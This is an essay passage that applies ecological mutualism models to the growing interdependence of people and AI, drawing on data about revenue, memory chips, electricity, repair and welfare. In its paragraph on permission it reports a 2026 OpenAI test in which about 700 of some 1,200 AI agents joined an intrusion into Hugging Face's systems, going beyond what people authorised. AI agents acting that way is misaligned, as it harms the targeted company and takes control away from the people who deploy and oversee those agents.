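People supply data largely as a by-product of using AI. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which users' choices become training data and the trained systems influence what users choose next. AI systems depend less on users for data where they can check their own attempts, as they can with formal proofs, because each verified success is new data that no user provided.

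Revenue is the closest thing to a benefit that people give AI in return for its help, and AI's growth increasingly depends on it. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies can no longer fund their data centres from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction depends on whether investors expect a return. Major model providers reported five times as much revenue as a year earlier and three times as many active users. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects such growth to let the leading labs buy a larger share of the world's chips. But companies earn revenue from whatever customers will pay for, so it tracks benefits to customers better than benefits to everyone else. If firms run largely by AI became the main customers, revenue would barely measure benefits to people.

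Repair has the clearest role in theory but the least data. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI that helps people can do better in the long run if people preferentially restore helpful systems after a failure, but this advantage shrinks as AI learns to restore itself. The obvious way to measure this shift is to track the share of serious data-centre faults fixed without people each year. AI could also come to depend less on people for energy if machines took over running power plants, but for now the slow steps, such as building turbines and connecting sites to the grid, still need people.

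Permission is easier to observe. People still decide which systems to deploy and fund, but AI systems do not always stay within what people have allowed. Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI test in 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident means that a modeller should not equate the amount of AI activity people have authorised with the amount that takes place, though it does not by itself make AI independent of people.

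Dependence can also grow on the human side. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises work by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, who imagine a union in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. They note that people who rely on AI for memory, decisions and coordination may find it increasingly difficult to manage without it. In the models' terms, people would be moving from facultative towards obligate mutualism. The pair could then acquire a threshold that it does not have now, and a failure of AI that pushed it below that threshold would set off a decline in both. One sign of this would be hospitals, banks or power grids coping worse during an AI outage than they did before they adopted AI.

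### When both sides need the same things

A partner can both help and compete, like the yeast strains that exchanged amino acids while filling the same tube. For people and AI, the clearest current example is competition for memory chips. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, attributes shortages across several industries to AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a report that Apple raised its device prices because memory had become more expensive, which means that even customers who never use AI pay for some of its growth.

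Competition for electricity is mild globally but can be severe in places where many data centres want to connect. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will not build all of them, and they often ask for a larger connection than they need. Worldwide, electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025. Combined with the IEA's figures, this implies that data centres accounted for about a tenth of the increase.

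Growth in electricity demand can help or harm other users. When a power system has spare capacity, a large, steady customer spreads the fixed costs over more electricity, which can lower prices. If supply is tight, serving that customer requires new investment, and that can push prices up. The IEA adds that the outcome depends on policy, such as who pays for grid upgrades.

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could also save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. But the savings would be spread over many fuels and industries, while data centres will draw their power from particular grids, so a more efficient steelworks abroad would not help households on a strained local grid.

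Land is harder to assess as a limit. The equipment is becoming more compact, and by 2027 a rack the size of a refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. This suggests that land for the buildings will limit AI less than power will. But power plants and transmission lines also take up land, and local opposition can block a site long before the country runs out of space.

In explicit-resource models, a shared resource bounds both populations only if they cannot jointly produce more of it. Memory meets that condition only temporarily. Nvidia has asked TSMC, the largest chipmaker, to consider making memory as well, and Howell already discusses the risk of overcapacity. The present shortage reduces the memory available to people for some years, but it is poor evidence of a lasting limit on humans or AI.

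### Objections to the analogy

Lotka–Volterra models of mutualism require only that each side's growth depends on how much there is of both, so they can still apply when one side owns the other. Leaf-cutting ants plant and tend their fungus, for example, and ecologists treat the two as mutualists. People design AI, buy the chips and decide whether to build another data centre, so its growth looks more like investment than reproduction, but ownership alone does not put it outside the theory.

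The objection is stronger against the assumption of constant coefficients. Unlike ants, investors can act on forecasts, so they may stop building years before a shortage arrives or build far too much in anticipation of demand. Among shareholders, users and the neighbours of a data centre, some can also gain while others lose, so a model with one human population and one benefit coefficient may hide a transfer between them. A useful model would at least separate people who own AI from those who do not.

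A harder problem is that AI has no settled unit of measurement, and its growth in 2025 varies widely with what one counts. Chip sales, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled, while electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by only 50%. The IEA also reports that the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have risen at least fifteenfold, but many newer uses need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

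A modeller can measure AI in electricity to study competition with households, in chips to study manufacturing limits, or in completed tasks to study benefits. But a limit in one unit does not imply a limit in another. If data centres' electricity use stopped growing, they could still complete more tasks each year as efficiency improved. Anyone who describes AI as bounded therefore has to specify which quantity is bounded, and the harm or benefit in question should depend on that quantity.

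Population size is also a poor measure of human welfare, since people often have fewer children as they get richer. A model can replace the human population with a measure of living standards, such as the income per person that economists model. The test for runaway growth still works, but its terms change meaning. For example, self-limitation now represents whatever makes further gains in income harder, rather than crowding.

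Income per person is an incomplete measure of welfare. In Jones and Tonetti's fully automated economy, average income grows without limit while the share that goes to the owners of capital rises to 100%, so people who live by their work could lose everything.

Even a stable, bounded outcome may be bad. In experiments by Hoek and colleagues, one yeast strain settled at a lower density with its partner than it reached alone, and the stability test would not have revealed this. Lo and Zhao likewise find that evolution can favour AI that helps people, but too little for them to survive. Rainey and Hochberg think that a merger of humans and AI need not be threatening, since many major steps in evolution took away the participants' autonomy and led to more stable organisms. That is little reassurance to the participants, who may value their autonomy more than the stability of what replaces them.

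This objection is correct, and meeting it requires a further condition. Boundedness rules out predictions of unlimited growth, but it doesn't show whether people are well off. For that, the human side must settle above the level it would reach without AI (r₁/α₁ in the basic model), on measures that people care about. That level is hard to observe now that so many people use AI, so comparing places or groups that adopted it at different times may be the best substitute.

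| Condition | Term in the model | Observable | Present evidence | What would show that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's growth slows as AI becomes more abundant | AI's self-limitation, α₂ | Yearly growth of installed computing power, at a given level of revenue | Growth fell from nearly fourfold to threefold on Epoch AI's figures; memory and grid connections are scarce | Growth stays as fast or speeds up for several years as the stock increases |
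| People's gains from AI level off | Maximum benefit to people, b/h | Confirmed findings, or income, at different levels of AI use | 41% of scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues have growing backlogs; no measured curve | Gains keep rising in proportion to AI use, even where results need experiments |
| AI still depends on people | AI's growth rate without people, r₂, below zero | Share of repairs, power supply and funding that involves no people | People still run all three; data on repair are lacking | AI facilities maintain, power and replace themselves for long periods |
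| AI helps people more than it competes with them | Net effect of more AI on people | Power and device prices where AI grows quickly, set against gains from using it | Device prices have risen with memory costs; the effect on power prices varies by place, according to the IEA | Most people's costs rise by more than their gains |
| People end up better off than without AI | Human equilibrium above r₁/α₁ | Typical incomes, health and control over decisions, compared between early and late adopters | Scientists report time savings; no comparison covers welfare as a whole | These measures fall, or lag behind those of late adopters, as AI use grows |
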